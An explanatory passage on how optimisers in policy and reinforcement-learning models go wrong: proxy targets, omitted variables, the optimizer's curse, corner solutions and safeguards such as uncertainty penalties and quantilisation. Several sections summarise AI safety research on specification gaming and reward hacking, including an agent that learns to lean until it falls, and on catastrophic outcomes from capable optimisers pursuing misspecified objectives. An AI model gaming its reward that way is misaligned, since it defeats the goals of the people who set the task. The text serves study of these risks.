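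### Health costs in place of health needs

A model can also harm people by predicting the wrong outcome. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) measured such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. A large US hospital used a commercial program to choose patients with serious health needs for extra help, such as additional nursing and easier appointments. But the program ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. By industry estimates, similar tools were screening about 200 million Americans a year.

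The researchers compared the program's scores with the medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Among those whose scores were high enough for automatic entry to the care programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups and did not use race as an input. The gap arose because care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it.

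The team then trained new models on the same data and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The company behind the program confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores by 84%.

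Soon after the study appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the company's owner, UnitedHealth, demanding that it stop using the program unless it could show that the program did not discriminate. In 2021, Obermeyer and others published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises organisations to write down what they ideally want to predict and compare it with what their software predicts. A 2024 federal rule requires health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Checking only the inputs would not have revealed the problem in this case, because the fault was in what the program was designed to predict.

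### What environmental rewards count

Much recent work on natural resources uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and learns which ones produce the highest total score. The score for each step is called the reward, and the formula that calculates it, the reward function, serves as the objective.

Zuccotto, Castellini and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning applications in environmental sustainability*, found 181 papers and examined 35 of them in detail. Those 35 measured success in many ways, including energy use, operating cost, greenhouse gas emissions and travel time. Even similar measures can favour different people. One of the traffic studies calculated travel time per person as well as for vehicles, and the per-person measure gives a full bus more weight than a car with one occupant. The review's seven research questions cover matters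 such as methods, measures of success and technical challenges, but not what the measures leave out.

The studies that use the AYS model show how much the reward affects the policy. *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019) compares two rewards, one that gives 1 for every step within set environmental and economic limits and one based on the distance from those limits. The program's path through the simulation depended on which reward it was given. In the 2022 study with the growth lever, the author suspected that the reward was biasing the results and tried a simpler one, which gave the program 1 for reaching a sustainable state, -1 for crossing a limit and 0 otherwise.

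The simulation can also introduce an omission. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) gave two simulated regions the same reward for staying within the limits, but exposed one of them to only a quarter of the climate damage. That region behaved much like one rewarded for economic output. An analyst who checked only the reward function would have missed the problem. The study makes only limited claims about real countries.

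Rewards for managing forests and farmland combine quantities with different units, so someone has to decide how much weight each one gets. *BoreaRL* (2025), a simulation of northern forests, has separate rewards for storing carbon and keeping the ground frozen. To put them on similar scales, its designers divide carbon by 2 kg per square metre per year and thaw by 40 degree-days per year. If a user then adds the two rewards, storing one kilogram of carbon per square metre counts as much as preventing 20 degree-days of thaw, a trade-off the user may never have considered.

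*RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026) makes this choice more openly. Its reward adds up the estimated value of the services that each type of land provides, with bonuses for connected habitat and for trees beside water. Cropland is assigned a value here, so a plan that removes it loses that value. The paper notes that planners can adjust the weights to suit their priorities, and its tests show that different weights produce different plans.

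A variable may do badly even when the objective includes it. In a standard test problem, a program manages sea otters and the abalone they eat, both endangered. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that maximising the sum of the two species' scores gave 4 for one and 87 for the other. Maximising the lower score gave 27 and 38, which is a smaller total but much better for the weaker species. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same tendency with other learning methods, which increased the dominant species and neglected the weaker one.

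The choice can also depend on whose enjoyment counts. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) searches for fishing rules under several objectives, including a "trophy" function that favours large fish. This function is better suited to anglers who want a prize catch than to people who fish for food.

| Work | What earns a reward | What earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AYS climate studies | Staying within limits on carbon and output | A fair division of output between people |
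| *BoreaRL* | Stored carbon, frozen ground | Wildlife, income from timber |
| *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* | Services from land, connected habitat, trees beside water | Farmers keeping their own plots |
| Otter and abalone studies | Numbers of both species | Fishing incomes, other species |
| *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, trophy function | Catching large fish | Other species in the same water |

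These omissions are reasonable in research that tests a method, but they would matter if an official took the resulting policy as advice about a real forest or fishery.

### A test for each variable

To decide where a variable belongs, it helps to ask whether anyone can measure it, whether the policy can affect it, and who bears the loss if the model omits it. Rainfall is easy to measure, but a land-use policy hardly affects it, so it belongs among the circumstances. Food output is also measurable, and the policy affects it by changing the area of cropland. If the model omits it, people who already struggle to afford food will suffer most. The model should therefore predict food output and rule out any policy that would reduce it below a set minimum.

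Biodiversity is harder to measure because good counts exist for few species and few places. The model should still include it, with caution, because the policy clearly affects it and the damage may be permanent. Where no usable measure exists, the modeller can remove the policy options that would do the most harm, as Young and colleagues did with primary forest.

Farmers' livelihoods easily pass the first two parts of the test, since surveys can measure incomes and a change in land use affects them directly. The third part shows that a national or global average is not enough. A policy that concentrates its changes in a few districts could ruin the farmers there while keeping the average loss within the limit, so the constraint has to apply to each district separately.

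Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* proposes that developers publish "Reward Reports", which would document a system's reward function and the risks it creates for society. Such a report could include the answers to these questions and list the variables that the team considered but left out. The team should also ask the people who farm, fish or live in the affected places what is missing, before the search produces a plan that officials want to defend.

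## Why do optimisers recommend extreme policies?

Optimisers often recommend setting a policy variable to its highest or lowest allowed value, such as a fishing quota of zero or forest on every available hectare. Economists call this a corner solution. It can be the right policy, but it can also result from the shape of the objective, a variable missing from the objective or an error in the model. Perfect predictions would eliminate only the last of these causes.

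### The shape of the objective

Suppose a government has 100 units of money to divide between clinics, $x$, and schools, $y$, and its objective is a weighted sum:

$$J = 0.6x + 0.4y, \qquad x + y = 100$$

Moving one unit from schools to clinics adds 0.6 to the score and subtracts 0.4. The net gain of 0.2 is the same for every unit, so the optimiser gives clinics everything. If the government changes the weights to 0.49 for clinics and 0.51 for schools, moving a unit from clinics to schools gains only 0.02, but that is enough for the optimiser to give schools everything and leave clinics with nothing.

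The result is different if each extra unit does less good than the one before. A common way to express this is the natural logarithm, written ln, which rises more and more slowly:

$$J = 0.6 \ln x + 0.4 \ln y$$

An extra unit is now worth $0.6/x$ in clinics and $0.4/y$ in schools. If one is larger, moving money there raises the score, so the two must be equal at the best split, where $x$ is 60 and $y$ is 40.

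| Weights on clinics and schools | Best split with a weighted sum | Best split with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 100 and 0 | 60 and 40 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0 and 100 | 49 and 51 |

The logarithm also fixes part of the answer in advance. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the optimiser must give some money to every use on the list. A worthless programme added with a weight of 0.01 gets about one unit of money, and no evidence about the programme can reduce that to zero unless the weight changes. A moderate recommendation therefore does not prove that moderation is best. The choice between the two formulas should depend on how much good another clinic or school would do.

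A weighted sum can still produce a mixed plan if more than one limit applies. Suppose a farm has 100 hectares and 150 units of water. Wheat earns 6 per hectare and needs 2 units of water, while beans earn 4 and need 1. If water were unlimited, the best plan would be all wheat. With the water limit, the best plan is 50 hectares of each, which earns 500, compared with 450 for wheat alone and 400 for beans alone. If wheat's earnings rise to 7 per hectare, the best plan stays the same, but above 8 it has no beans. The weights, here the earnings per hectare, only determine which limits matter, and those limits then set the mix. In such problems there is always a best plan with no more activities than there are limits, so a model with thirty crops and a single limit on land will recommend one crop.

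This helps to explain why Young and colleagues' land-use system did so well with a few very large changes. Both of its original objectives are averages over all the cells on the map. If each hectare in a cell stores about the same amount of carbon when it becomes forest, the most efficient way to gain carbon is to convert as much as possible of the best cell before touching the next one. The plan would be more even if the objective gave more weight to the last remaining field in a district than to the first one converted.

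### Variables that the objective leaves out

Now suppose the same 100 units must also pay for parks, $z$, which people value but the objective omits. Parks get nothing, because moving any unit from parks to a use in the formula raises the score. The logarithms don't prevent this, since they apply only to the uses in the formula. The highest-scoring split is 60, 40 and 0.

Whether leaving out parks does harm depends on their true value. If the true value of a budget is $0.6x + 0.4y + 0.3z$, an optimiser with the complete formula would also have given parks nothing, so the omission does no harm. But if parks have diminishing returns too, the first few units spent on them are worth a great deal, and the optimiser cuts those units along with the rest.

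Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. They describe the state of the world as a list of $L$ quantities, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and make these assumptions:

- People's true welfare $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every quantity.
- Resources limit what is possible. The limit has the form $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with every quantity, so more of anything leaves less room for the rest.
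- Each quantity $s_i$ has a floor $b_i$, below which it cannot fall.
- The objective is continuous, rises with some of the quantities and ignores at least one.
- The optimiser keeps going until the score is as high as it can get.

Their first result is that if the process settles, every omitted quantity is at its floor. If an omitted quantity were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free resources that the optimiser could use to raise a quantity in the objective. The score would go up, so the process would not have settled. They remark that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", as when parks are worth only 0.3 per unit.

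Their second result gives the conditions for a severe loss. For every level of welfare, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a compact set, meaning one that includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad. If this condition holds and the floor of an omitted quantity is low enough, full optimisation pushes true welfare down to any given level. If the condition fails, an optimiser can maximise at least one incomplete objective without doing this damage.

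Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under some technical assumptions, the compactness condition holds if the welfare gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a quantity grows. The same property kept the split between clinics and schools at 60 and 40. Diminishing returns thus protect the variables included in the objective and increase the harm from leaving one out.

One example is a website that recommends content. Welfare is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The optimiser's objective includes only revenue and engagement. As it optimises, true welfare rises, levels off and then falls. If none of the four can go below zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would give a total of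 20.

The theorem assumes that all the quantities compete for the same resources, so it does not cover cases where, for example, the trees that store carbon also shelter birds. A high floor limits the damage. If the law guarantees each district a park, the optimiser can reduce parks only to the legal minimum. Omitting a quantity does no damage if the policy cannot affect it, as with primary forest in the land-use system. Every gain in the score is then a real gain, provided the objective values the included quantities correctly.

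The theorem also does not apply to a search that stops early. Real ministries have a few policy levers with narrow ranges and cannot reach every possible state of the world, so they may stay in the early phase in which welfare rises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that each small step can raise welfare if people keep revising the objective so that it always contains the quantities that matter most at that moment. This guarantee requires an optimiser that never wastes resources. Without that assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the optimiser off at once.

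Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related conclusion about the strength of the search. They show that, under certain conditions, a very capable optimiser causes a catastrophe when it pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes and matches people's preferences imperfectly. Under the same conditions, an optimiser that acts at random is harmless, and one whose ability is limited by the right amount gives valuable results. They also observe that most documented cases of programs exploiting a faulty objective have been benign. They are concerned with highly capable AI in situations where almost every possible outcome is far worse than the present. This is plausible for a system that can rearrange the whole world, but not for a model that sets one tax rate.

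These proofs describe a mechanism but don't measure how often it operates. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson) sets out what a formal model must contain before it can test the claim that nearly any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction. One requirement is that the things people care about must not appear in the model as ready-made quantities. The theorem on omitted variables does include them as ready-made quantities, so by this standard it could not settle that claim. The theorem is more useful for a model of a budget or a forest, because officials do trade such quantities against each other.

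### Errors that favour the winner

An optimiser can overestimate the value of the policy it picks even if the objective is complete and has the right shape. Suppose a model scores ten policies that are all truly worth 0. Each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no single score is biased. But the optimiser picks the highest score, which usually has a large positive error. On average, the highest of the ten scores is 1.54.

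Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. The size follows from the distribution of the highest of $n$ scores, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. If $F(v)$ is the chance that one score is below $v$, the chance that all $n$ are below $v$ is $F(v)^n$. The average of the highest score is then

$$E[\max] = \int v \; n\, F(v)^{n-1} f(v)\, dv$$

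where $f$ is the density that belongs to $F$.

| Number of policies, all truly worth 0 | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The policies don't have to be equally good for the winner to be overrated. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of policy $i$ and $V_i$ for its score. Let $i^{*}$ be the policy with the highest score and $i'$ the one that is truly best. Then

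$$V_{i^{*}} - \mu_{i^{*}} \;\ge\; V_{i^{*}} - \mu_{i'} \;\ge\; V_{i'} - \mu_{i'}$$

The first step holds because $\mu_{i'}$ is at least as large as $\mu_{i^{*}}$, and the second because $V_{i^{*}}$ is the highest score. The last expression is the error in the score of one particular policy, and it averages zero because the scores are unbiased. The first expression is the amount by which the winning policy's score exceeds its true value. It is at least as large as the last expression, so its average cannot be negative.

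Real differences between the policies make the disappointment smaller. Suppose three policies have true values of −1, 0 and 1, and their estimates have the same random errors as before. The optimiser picks the best policy 73% of the time, and the chosen policy's score is too high by 0.54 on average. If the true values are −2, 0 and 2, these figures become 92% and 0.21. The original article gave the average disappointments as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in a simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Ben-Haim still reproduces the old figures.

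Errors that the policies share also inflate the winner's score less than independent errors do. Suppose two policies are equally good, and each score is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high in three cases out of four, so the winner is overrated by 0.5 on average. If the two errors are always the same, the winner is not overrated on average. Policies scored by the same model share many errors, so the figures for 100 or 1,000 independent scores overstate the problem for 1,000 similar policies. The program that evolved pandemic restrictions tested up to 27,500 networks, but it bred them from one another and used a single predictor for all of them, so their errors must have overlapped heavily.

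The winning policy tends to be extreme as well as disappointing because a model's errors tend to be larger where it has less data. Suppose ten policies resemble what governments have already tried, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1. Ten others are unlike anything in the records, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 3. All twenty policies are truly worth 0. The highest score averages about 1.5 among the familiar policies and about 4.6 among the unfamiliar ones, and an unfamiliar policy wins about 96% of the time. Even if each unfamiliar policy were truly worth −1, their highest score would average about 3.6 and one of them would usually win.

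This can affect the decision as well as the forecast. If all the scores are equally unreliable and nothing else is known about the policies, the policy with the highest score is still the best choice, and the only mistake is to expect too much of it. If some scores are less reliable than others, the highest score may belong to a bad policy that the model predicts poorly. Smith and Winkler recommend treating the scores sceptically and combining them with prior expectations. This requires an estimate of how unreliable each score is.

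### Optimising the world in the 1970s

An early attempt to find the best policy for the whole world ran into these problems. In *World Dynamics* (1971), the engineer Jay Forrester published World2, a system dynamics model with five stocks: population, capital, the share of capital in agriculture, pollution and natural resources. The next year, a group of Dutch universities and companies began the Global Dynamics project, which added policy levers to the model and searched for their best settings up to 2100.

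A mid-1970s study by de Jong and Dercksen, at Eindhoven University of Technology, describes part of this work. Their four policy variables were the shares of the world's industrial and service output spent on birth control, reinvestment, pollution control and protecting natural resources. The objective multiplied quality of life by population for each year from 1970 to 2100, summed the results, and added terms for the state of the world at the end of that period. Multiplying by population affects how many people the best plan contains.

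World2 contains many curves, which made it slow to run on the computers of the time. The project therefore also used a simplified version that replaced the curves with straight lines. Deaths per year were

$$\text{deaths} = 0.028 \times \text{population} \times f(\text{pollution}) \times (2.6 - 1.6\,m)$$

where $m$ is the material living standard, about 1 in 1970, and $f$ raises deaths as pollution grows. The last factor is 1 when $m$ is 1, and it falls as people become richer, which is reasonable. But it reaches zero when $m$ is 1.625 and is negative above that. At a living standard of 2 and the pollution level of 1970, the death rate is −1.7% a year, so the population grows by 1.7% a year even if nobody is born.

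The straight lines approximated Forrester's model quite well near the path that the world follows without any new policy. But an optimiser isn't limited to policies that stay near that path. De Jong and Dercksen write that the negative death rates strongly influenced the best policy and were one of the main reasons it differed so much from the full model's. They kept using the simplified model after finding this fault because it was a convenient test problem for comparing search methods.

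The comparison worked well as a test of search methods. The six methods followed different routes, and all ended within 0.01 of a score of 178.91. This agreement was not evidence that the result was reliable, because all six had searched the same faulty model.

The full model had proper curves, but there the optimum lay near a material living standard of 12, about twelve times the level of 1970. The world had never been close to such a level, so history gave little guidance on how births, deaths and pollution would respond. One of the project's own formulas shows the difficulty. It multiplied the birth rate by

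$$e^{-25\,u\,m}$$

where $u$ is the share of output spent on birth control. When $m$ is 1, spending 1% of output reduces births by 22%. When $m$ is 12, the same 1% reduces them by 95%. The first figure is at least imaginable, but the second assumes that a rule chosen for a much poorer world still works, and that nearly everyone would stop having children because a service was well funded.

To prevent "unrealistic values", the project kept the share of output for reinvestment between 0.198 and 0.242, which is 10% either side of 0.22. Reinvestment was the only lever that entered the equations for the stocks as a simple multiple. Spending on the other three had diminishing returns, so the optimiser would tend to choose middle values for them. For a lever without diminishing returns, the reasoning from the clinics and schools applies at each moment, and the best plan often jumps from one limit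 to the other, which engineers call bang-bang control.

Limits like these keep a lever in a familiar range, but when the best setting is at a limit, whoever chose the limit has determined the policy. Outcomes can still move outside their familiar range. The living standard rose to about 12 even though reinvestment could vary by only 10% either way. In World2, the living standard depends mainly on capital per person, so it can rise because capital grows or because the population falls.

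Burns and Malone (1974), in *Optimization Techniques Applied to the Forrester Model of the World*, had meanwhile optimised World2 in the United States with two methods, one that looks for the best fixed settings and one that looks for the best path over time. They suggested that such methods could provide objective information about how the model behaves and so help people judge whether it is valid and useful. Reggiani (1976), in *Comments on "On Optimization Techniques Applied to the Forrester Model of the World"*, questioned the validity of their criterion, the formula that defines what counts as best, and suggested an alternative approach. More computing could not have resolved this disagreement, because an optimiser uses whatever criterion it is given.

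A broader objection was also raised, that models of society are too uncertain to justify looking for an optimum at all. Burns and Malone (1976), in *Comments on "Optimizing Models of Social Systems"*, replied that a precise formula for what a society values is as legitimate as a precise formula for how it works. They defended optimisation as a way to understand a model and as a supplement to more intuitive methods. The Dutch experience supports this modest claim. The simplified model looked sound until an optimiser reached the region where it predicted negative deaths, so the search was a useful test of the model even though the policy it recommended was worthless.

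### When is an extreme policy right?

Some extreme policies are correct. Suppose each tonne of a pesticide saves crops worth 3 and causes illness that costs 10. Every tonne, including the first, then does a net harm of 7, so the best policy is a ban. Permitting half the current use would only halve the harm. More generally, zero is the best setting for a policy lever if every unit does more harm than good.

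The pesticide formula is a weighted sum, like the one that allocated all the money to clinics, but its recommendation is much harder to overturn. Using any of the pesticide would be worthwhile only if the estimate of harm were more than three times too high. Changing the weights on clinics and schools from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.49 and 0.51 was enough to reverse that plan.

A ban on a poisonous pesticide also requires little extrapolation. People farmed before the pesticide existed and some regions may never have used it, so there are data on farming without it. By contrast, nobody had data on a world with twelve times the living standard of 1970. An extreme setting of one lever can be something countries have already experienced, and no country may have tried a particular combination of moderate settings.

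Omitted variables can still change which policy is best. If the same chemical kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria, a ban could increase malaria, which an objective with only crops and poisonings leaves out. The best policy might then be to ban the chemical on farms and allow it in houses. Substitutes matter too, because farmers may replace a banned pesticide with a worse one.

In other cases, finishing the job brings benefits that partial progress does not. Most of the benefit of a bridge comes with the final section, and a country that eliminates a disease can eventually stop paying for routine vaccination, while one that removes 95% of cases has to continue. When returns increase in this way, the best choice may be to do the whole job or none of it. Whether to start depends on the chance of finishing, which is hard to estimate from the records of countries that stopped halfway.

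## What keeps a recommendation close to what the data support?

An analyst can keep a policy search closer to the evidence by limiting the policy levers, penalising uncertain predictions, accepting a policy that is good enough, or testing each policy under many models. Each safeguard catches only some errors and will sometimes reject a policy that would have worked.

### Limits on levers and on the speed of change

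A hard limit keeps a policy lever within a chosen range, usually one that governments have already tried. A rate limit restricts how far the lever may move in a year, which gives officials time to compare the model's predictions with the results.

A limit on how much a policy may change often determines which policy is recommended. Suppose a model predicts the same carbon gain from every hectare of new forest, and a plan may convert at most 1% of a region's land each year. The best twenty-year plan then converts 20% of the land. With a limit of 2%, it would convert 40%, even though the evidence about forests is the same.

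Analysts can show how much a limit affects the result by calculating its shadow price, the amount by which the best score would rise if the limit were one unit looser. The farm in the previous section had 100 hectares and 150 units of water, and its best plan earned 500. With 151 units of water, it could grow 51 hectares of wheat and 49 of beans and earn 502, so the shadow price of water is 2. When a limit has a high shadow price, the reasons for it need as much scrutiny as the model.

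Limits on how quickly a policy can change do the most harm in an emergency. Suppose infections double every week and a government can tighten a restriction by only one grade a week. If the weaker grades do little, infections will quadruple between the first step and the third.

Limiting each lever separately also allows untried combinations of familiar settings. One remedy is to limit the distance between a policy and the data. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) does this for aircraft wings. It measures how far each design is from its twenty nearest neighbours in the training data and prevents the optimiser from exceeding a fixed distance. To apply this to policies, somebody would have to decide how many grades of school closure equal one grade of workplace closure, and that decision would affect which policies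 count as close to the data.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Instead of forbidding unfamiliar policies, an analyst can mark them down:

$$S(p) = \hat{J}(p) - k\,\sigma(p)$$

Here $\hat{J}(p)$ is the predicted value of policy $p$, $\sigma(p)$ is the standard error of that prediction (the typical size of its error), and $k$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one policy has a predicted value of 10 with a standard error of 1, and another has a predicted value of 12 with a standard error of 4. With $k = 1$ their scores are 9 and 8, so the optimiser chooses the first. If $k$ were below two thirds, it would choose the second. The value of $k$ cannot be determined from the data, because it expresses how much predicted gain the decision-maker will give up for reliability.

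The penalty counteracts the optimiser's curse, but a weak penalty may not be enough. In the previous section's example, an unfamiliar policy beat equally good familiar ones about 96% of the time because its errors were three times as large. This still happens about 71% of the time with $k = 1$ and about 29% with $k = 2$. If the search covers more unfamiliar policies, $k$ has to be larger.

*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (Guo, 2026) combines a penalty of this form with a hard limit that lets the program choose only actions the data support. The paper treats the penalised score as a decision rule. The score is a valid lower bound on the true value only under further statistical assumptions.

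A common way to estimate the standard error is to train many models on the same records and measure how much their predictions differ. This works when the predictions differ because data are scarce, but it misses any error the models share. A hundred models trained on confounded records could all make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty would be small. The penalty also does not help with an outcome the objective omits, because $\sigma$ describes only errors in the predicted score.

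### How well does pessimism work?

Much of the evidence on uncertainty penalties comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of records to make a series of decisions, without being able to try new actions. To value an action, the program typically adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the best action that could follow. Because it picks the highest of several uncertain estimates at every step, the overestimates build up.

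Most methods use some form of pessimism, which means penalising options that are poorly documented in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) sets out the theoretical benefit. Suppose a thousand towns have tried one traffic scheme and three have tried another. Without a penalty, the program can be relied on to choose well only if the records cover every scheme well, whereas with a penalty it needs good records of just one good scheme, because a lucky result in three towns no longer outweighs solid evidence from a thousand. The drawback, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the program avoids poorly documented options even when they might be very good.

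*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows this drawback in a small test. A program repeatedly chooses between two options. The first gives a reward half the time, and the records cover it thoroughly but contain nothing about the second. With a large enough penalty, the program always picks the first, however good the second is. Without the penalty, it tries the second for a while and then settles on whichever is better. It loses a little reward if the second is worse and gains a lot if the second is much better.

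They also tried penalties of different sizes on standard benchmarks in which simulated robots run and hop. A score of 100 is roughly an expert's performance.

| Size of penalty | Average score, 12 D4RL tasks | Average score, 9 NeoRL tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

Small penalties made little difference on the first benchmark, and large ones lowered scores on both. These are averages, and the effects varied widely. On one hopping task a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, while large penalties lowered scores most where the records came from poor decisions. The comparison also favours no penalty, because Ni and colleagues had chosen the program's other settings for that version. Even with no penalty, the program stopped each simulation when its uncertainty exceeded anything in the data. The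 best pessimistic rivals still scored higher on both benchmarks, at 83.6 and 73.3.

Other recent results are just as mixed. In *UBP2* (2026), which trains programs on robot tasks such as opening a drawer, penalising uncertainty when the programs were in use substantially lowered performance on most tasks. Its developers suspect that their uncertainty measure showed where the program could usefully explore rather than where it was likely to fail. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 114 datasets of robot, navigation and video-game tasks. No method was best on every dataset, and careful tuning often changed the ranking. Once tuned, plain imitation of the recorded decisions was much more competitive than earlier comparisons had suggested.

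Tuning a program's settings is a serious obstacle for public policy. Ni and colleagues followed the usual practice of choosing some settings by how well the finished program did in the real task. To do the same, a government would have to try each version on its citizens. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the settings from past data alone. Its estimate of performance had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true performance on 18 of 28 tuning tasks, so the method might well have chosen badly on the other ten.

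### Satisficing and quantilisation

Another approach is satisficing, which means accepting any policy that scores above a threshold instead of searching for the best one. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, define it more strictly, as meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single objective to the extreme. Under this definition, extra income could not make up for a shortage of clean water, for example. They also support caps on energy and material use, which are hard limits of the kind described above.

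Thresholds protect only the quantities someone has listed. They also do not determine which acceptable policy to choose. If any policy can meet a threshold on the score, the highest-scoring policy meets it too, so an optimiser that returns its usual extreme answer may also be satisficing.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to choose a policy called quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The analyst starts with a collection of ordinary policies, such as those that governments have adopted, and ranks them by score. A program then draws one at random from the best fraction $q$.

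Its advantage is a bound on harm that the objective does not count. Let $D(p)$ be the share of policy $p$ among the ordinary policies, $Q(p)$ the chance that the program draws it, and $h(p)$ its hidden harm, which is never negative. A policy in the best fraction has its chance multiplied by $1/q$, and all the others have no chance. (A policy on the boundary may get slightly less than the full multiple.) So for every policy

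$$Q(p) \le \frac{D(p)}{q}$$

Multiplying both sides by $h(p)$ and adding up over all policies gives

$$\sum_p Q(p)\,h(p) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_p D(p)\,h(p)$$

The left side is the expected hidden harm of the policy drawn, and the sum on the right is the average hidden harm of ordinary policies. With $q = 0.1$, the expected harm that the objective misses under quantilisation is therefore at most ten times the average for ordinary policies.

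Suppose there are 100 ordinary policies, of which one causes a hidden harm of 50 and the rest cause none. The average harm is 0.5. If the harmful policy scores in the top ten, the program draws it one time in ten, so the expected harm is 5, exactly the bound. If it has the highest score, an optimiser would choose it every time, causing a harm of 50. An optimiser that could choose policies outside the list might cause even more harm. The guarantee depends on the random draw, so it would not hold if a minister looked through the top ten and always took the first.

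The derivation also assumes that hidden effects are only harmful. If half of the ordinary policies have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10, the average hidden effect is zero, but the best-scoring half may be the harmful half. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the bound to this case. If ordinary policies do a net hidden harm of $k$ on average (a different $k$ from the one in the penalty) and no policy has a hidden benefit above $c$, the expected harm is at most $k/q + (1-q)c/q$. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, there is no guarantee.

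He also tested the method on three simulated tasks with faulty objectives. In one, a program meant to hop forwards was rewarded for leaning forwards, and under full optimisation it learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilisation did better than full optimisation on all three tasks by the true measure. But it clearly beat plain imitation of human players on only one, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

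This protection depends mostly on ordinary policies being safe. The essay *when to use quantilization* gives the intuition that people may forget to mention a possible failure in the objective but should not often cause that failure themselves. If ordinary policies already do great harm that nobody records, a limit of ten times that harm is not reassuring. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a related failure in a small example, where a faulty score favoured a bad output that the starting system already sometimes produced. A method that limited departures from that system still reduced the true reward from about 0.31 to 0.04, while the faulty score rose to 0.87.

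Another difficulty with national policy is that there may be only a few dozen comparable past policies, and the top 1% of fifty policies would contain less than one. The bound also weakens when a government makes a series of decisions. If a program draws a new policy separately in each of three years with $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely as before, because each draw can multiply its probability by ten. MIRI likewise notes that quantilisation does badly in repeated games.

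### Testing a policy under many models

In robust decision-making, analysts test each policy under many models and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. The method suits cases where experts disagree about how the world works and cannot say how likely each model is to be right. Analysts can score each policy under each model and calculate its regret, which is the gap between its score and the best score any policy gets under that model.

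| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | −8 | 8 | 12 |
| B | 11 | 9 | 3 | 7.7 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Policy A has the highest average. Policy C has the best worst case, never scoring below 4, but it scores far below the best policy if model 1 is right. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) says that choosing by the worst case is often too conservative. Policy B has the smallest maximum regret. If any score of 3 or more is acceptable, B and C pass under every model. If the threshold is 5, A and B each pass under two models and C passes under none, so the choice of threshold also matters.

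Regret also depends on which policies are on the list. A policy D that scores 0, 22 and −10 would have the largest maximum regret, so the rule would not select it. But adding D raises B's maximum regret to 13, because D scores 22 under model 2. A's maximum regret stays at 12, so the rule now selects A.

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied the regret rule to climate policy. They built 100 models from published components of economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They found the best path of emissions cuts for each model, then tested every path under every model. The path with the smallest maximum regret eliminates net emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years sooner than the path that does best on average with each model counted equally. Minimising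 average regret instead of maximum regret made almost no difference before 2050.

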